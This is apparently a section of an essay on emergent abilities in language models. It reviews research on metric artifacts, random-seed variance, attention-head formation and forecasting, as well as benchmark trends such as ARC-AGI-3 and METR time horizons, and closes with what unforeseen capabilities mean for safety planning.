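Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged this argument more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tested them at intervals during training, and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

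Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. A model that always gave the first option all the probability would get 1.5, so it could halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that this also happened with LaMDA. They read the rescored results as showing that only the largest model did better than guessing.

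This is good evidence that the metric doesn't explain everything, but it shows only a turning point after which scores climb gradually. They also didn't try continuous metrics on GSM8K, where exact match could still explain the flat stretch. An observer who had watched the 1.5-billion-parameter model pass the threshold could have predicted the loss at which the 32-billion-parameter model would start to improve, but she would have had no basis for that prediction before the smaller model crossed it.

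On MMLU, part of the threshold may come from the answer format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance only when researchers scored the text of each option instead of its letter. The model seems to have known some of the answers without being able to match them to their letters. Learning to match them is a real change in a model, but a much narrower one than learning the 57 subjects that MMLU covers.

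Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer another explanation for the flat stretch. Using 56 models, they found that performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply under a continuous score. When they sorted the questions by difficulty, they found opposing trends among the small models. As models grew, performance on easy questions improved and then worsened, while performance on hard questions worsened and then improved. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions recovered. Wu and Lo fitted the trends separately, using only models below the threshold, and forecast the later rise better than a standard curve did. This was easier than a real forecast because they already knew what shapes to look for, but it suggests that a rise can be sharp under a continuous metric and still be partly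 predictable.

The choice of metric can also make performance harder to predict from scale. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda, Koyejo and colleagues, reports this for a set of multiple-choice science questions. The log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers counted only the probability the model gave to the listed options, and switching to the Brier score made little difference. Forecasting the score is harder because it also requires forecasting how the model will distribute probability among the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three alternatives,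 but not if one alternative gets all of it.

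## Abrupt changes inside models, and who can predict them

Du and colleagues found a threshold on MMLU that still appeared under a different metric, so scoring rules can't explain every jump. Predicting the other jumps accurately doesn't make them less steep. To study these remaining jumps, some researchers repeat the same training run many times, or compare a model's internals just before and just after it gains an ability.

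### The same model with different seeds

A number called the seed determines the random values a model starts training with. Training large models is so expensive that graphs of score against size usually show only one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with hundreds of seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that added the longer numbers well and another that did badly.

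Success was more common among larger networks, and this alone can produce a jump. If a share *q* of the runs succeed with an average score *s*, and the rest average *f*, the average over all runs is

$$q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

If successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, raising the chance of success, *q*, from 0.4 to 0.6 lifts the average score only from 39% to 56%, but the median from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one network per size will probably see a jump, at a size that depends on the random seed. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed for which scores jumped with size and another for which they rose almost linearly.

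Network size also had an abrupt effect. None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers, but some runs succeeded once the networks had three layers. Most runs still failed until the networks were larger, so a graph with one run per size can put the threshold too high.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring doesn't explain them. They found a similar split on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. In each of 80 runs, they randomised the last layers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. One group of runs scored near zero because it didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run reached about that level or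 higher. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because partial retraining only approximates a full training run and the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the result of training as much as redrawing all the weights. Havlík thinks emergence is a real feature of how networks behave, which arguments about metrics miss. The split between seeds that succeed and seeds that fail supports his objection to those arguments. But extreme sensitivity to the starting weights limits only how well someone can predict at the start of training which seeds will succeed. An observer who knows that half the runs succeed gets 1 bit of surprisal from either result, unless she finds something to watch during training that helps her predict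 it.

### What changes at the jump

Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. A model has many attention heads, and each can learn its own pattern, such as putting all its weight on the previous token.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a string of numbers that had started to repeat. All ten models learned to do it at both 160 and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied by seed. In the models that learned it, the probability of the correct token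 stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps later. That probability is a continuous measure, so the jump wasn't an artifact of the metric.

Several attention heads developed clear patterns in the same interval. In the repetition task, one head began to attend to the previous token, which lets the model mark each token with the one before it. If 9 followed 1 earlier, the model marks that 9 as having come after 1. When 1 appears again, another head uses the mark to find the 9 and copy it.

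Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first copy that could do a task and imposed them on the copy before it, which couldn't. This recovered most of the improvement between the two copies. Some improvement was likely because they had picked the heads with the largest effect on that same prompt, but the earlier copy must already have had nearly everything else the task required.

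Their artificial tasks give cleaner evidence because the researchers knew the right attention pattern beforehand. In one, a network had to work out each new row of coloured cells from the row above, with each cell depending on only three neighbouring cells in that row. With rows of 512 cells, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers biased attention towards the right cells. With shorter rows, the plateau before improvement grew with the length of the row, and the same bias nearly eliminated it. So the delay in this task came from learning the attention pattern, and the networks learned the rest quickly.

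The Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are simple. GPT-3's jump to 80% on addition may have had a similar cause, but these experiments don't test that.

### Watching one component

If the previous-token head has to form before a model can copy, its formation might give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The 30 two-layer networks differed only in their random seed, and all learned the same artificial language. Howe recorded when each network formed the head and when it became able to copy from repeated text. The copying ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

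The two orders were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is an exact match. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. The best rule based on the loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the networks equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and at worst its warning came 25 steps after the event.

Howe used 15 of the networks to set prediction intervals and tested them on the other 15. The intervals had a median width of 300 steps and were meant to be right 90% of the time. They were right for all 15, although a method that is right exactly 90% of the time would do that about once in five attempts. Howe then applied the rule, fixed in advance, to new networks. It was right for all ten with a wider design and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

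Suppose two people follow one of these runs. One watches only the loss and knows from earlier runs that copying appears somewhere in a range of 1,750 steps. The other watches the head and, once it forms, has a range of 300. If each treats every step in her range as equally likely, and copying appears within both, the surprisal is about 2.5 bits lower for the second person:

$$\log_2\frac{1750}{300} \approx 2.5$$

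By Levin's definition, the same event in the same network is more emergent for the person watching the loss than for the other person. The difference depends on when they are asked about the event. She may know almost as much as the other person 50 steps before it, but not 900 steps before it. The abruptness is the same for both, because the record of the network's copying shows the same steep rise to anyone who reads it.

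Watching the component can also mislead. In Howe's first language, the previous-token head was useful only if text repeated. Howe then built a "trap" language in which the previous token always helps to predict the next, and trained ten networks that had no way of learning to copy. The head formed in all ten, and each was a false alarm. Here the better-equipped observer would have been the one surprised, because she would have expected an ability that never appeared. A rule that also required early signs of copying gave no false alarms, and in the networks that did learn to copy, it signaled the ability a median of 1,900 steps before it appeared.

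The fixed lead of 975 steps didn't hold everywhere either. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, the gap between the head and the ability more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{warning}}$$

Howe found this ratio after looking at 80 runs, then used it to set intervals for five new runs at another learning rate. All five results fell within the intervals.

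This is good evidence that an abrupt change can be predictable, but only for one ability in very small networks. Researchers already knew which component came before copying, but nobody knows this for most of the abilities people worry about.

### Emergence without surprise

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that neither surprise nor abruptness makes an ability emergent. The parts of the system must have organised so that an effective description works. Like Carroll and Parola's coarse theories, an effective description is shorter and uses only a few large-scale variables, but still predicts the behaviour. Emergence doesn't require a sudden change. Sudden changes can also happen without emergence, as when a computer program starts working only once someone adds the last missing piece.

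They list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold where the term applies:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation that calls for a new description |
| Compression | The system forms compressed representations and uses them to work better |
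| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities |
| Generalisation | What the system gains from one task helps it with different ones |

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce complex behaviour by interacting. For example, silicon and oxygen atoms form quartz, which generates a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained the atoms to produce one. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes from a rich environment, as it does for brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts every parameter of a model to fit an enormous body of text, so it may have built up an ability piece by piece, with no simpler organisation behind it. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores can't show emergence in a language model and that researchers have to look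 inside the model.

One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board, which would be a compressed representation. A later study described what the network had learned as a large "bag of heuristics". Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network relies on the picture is weak.

The Pythia experiments partly meet their standard. By describing the model in terms of a few attention heads, researchers can predict when it will copy and make the ability appear earlier. This description covers only one narrow skill, though, and may leave out much of what the rest of the network contributes.

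As with gliders, a good description of a network stays useful after everyone has learned it, and Levin's definition doesn't account for this. But the definition does cover another situation, in which a developer could have an excellent description of one ability and still be unprepared for the next.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubted in 2025 that language models have emergent intelligence, as opposed to emergent capabilities. They compared the models to calculators, which do arithmetic better than people but can't turn one method into another. They argued that a gifted mathematician does "more with less" by applying a few ideas to many problems.

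The comparison with calculators is much less convincing than it was. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A model can't have memorised a construction that didn't exist, so the proof answers one of Krakauer and colleagues' main worries about claimed abilities, at least in this case.

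The proof doesn't show how the network represents mathematics. A new construction could come from a compact internal theory, a very large search through possibilities, or some mixture of these. A program that checks the proof examines only the finished argument. A correct proof also doesn't show that the model achieved more with fewer resources, since that depends on how much computation and how many failed attempts went into it.

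### ARC-AGI-3 and the steady trend

Scores on public benchmarks still make larger jumps than the ones that started the dispute. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the most capable models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026.

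| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup, or harness, also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The adapted harness accounts for the last 37 points of the September result, but the model scored the other 62.7 without it. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is therefore only partly right to attribute the result to the harness.

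This rise doesn't show emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. Their definition compares smaller models with larger ones, so testing it requires a series of models that differ mainly in scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that combines changes in pre-training, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and alignment, any of which could have helped with the games. The table is organized by date rather than model size, so it can't show at what scale the ability appears or whether scale was responsible. The rise could still be emergent in Levin's sense for anyone who expected scores to stay low.

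ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down each game's rules as a compact symbolic model and invented a shorthand for keeping track of it. The symbolic model looks like an effective description of the game, but it was in Astra's written notes, and Krakauer and colleagues want to find one inside the network. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the symbolic models but complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, which made him less confident about what it can do and what risks it brings.

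Measures that combine many tasks have moved more steadily. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

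If a model gains hundreds of skills, each suddenly but at different times, their average can still rise smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues favour this explanation for why the loss falls so regularly while individual abilities jump. It also means that someone can predict the average well without knowing which skill will come next.

Even the total has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already above the long-run trend. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a range from 5 to 66, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. She had known the trend but hadn't known it was getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress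 on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### Why this matters for safety

Even if an ability is emergent only relative to what an observer knows, it can still harm people. Suppose a company releases a model without realising that it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish. The company has no safeguards ready because its staff didn't foresee the ability. Someone else may be able to predict it, but that doesn't help unless she tells the company in time.

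The experiments suggest three ways a developer could be surprised by a model's abilities. If one run in five learns an ability at some size, a company that trains a single model of that size has a four-in-five chance of missing it, and may wrongly conclude that the ability requires a larger model. A company that tests a model only in a standard setup may underestimate what users can get from it in a better one, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores illustrate. Staff who watch only the loss may not notice a change until it is already under way.

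Howe recommends that developers find the component that comes before a dangerous ability, watch it together with early signs of the ability, and measure false alarms on models deliberately prevented from learning the ability. This would be difficult for the largest models because researchers would first have to discover the right component, and companies usually train one such model at a time, with no version blocked from learning the ability for comparison.

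Forecasts of overall progress can't fill this gap, and they have also needed large corrections. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that how much AI was already speeding up AI research was "very unexpected". In August, the member of their group who expected the fastest progress had given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A developer who had planned safeguards around the August forecast would have needed them ready at least a year earlier.
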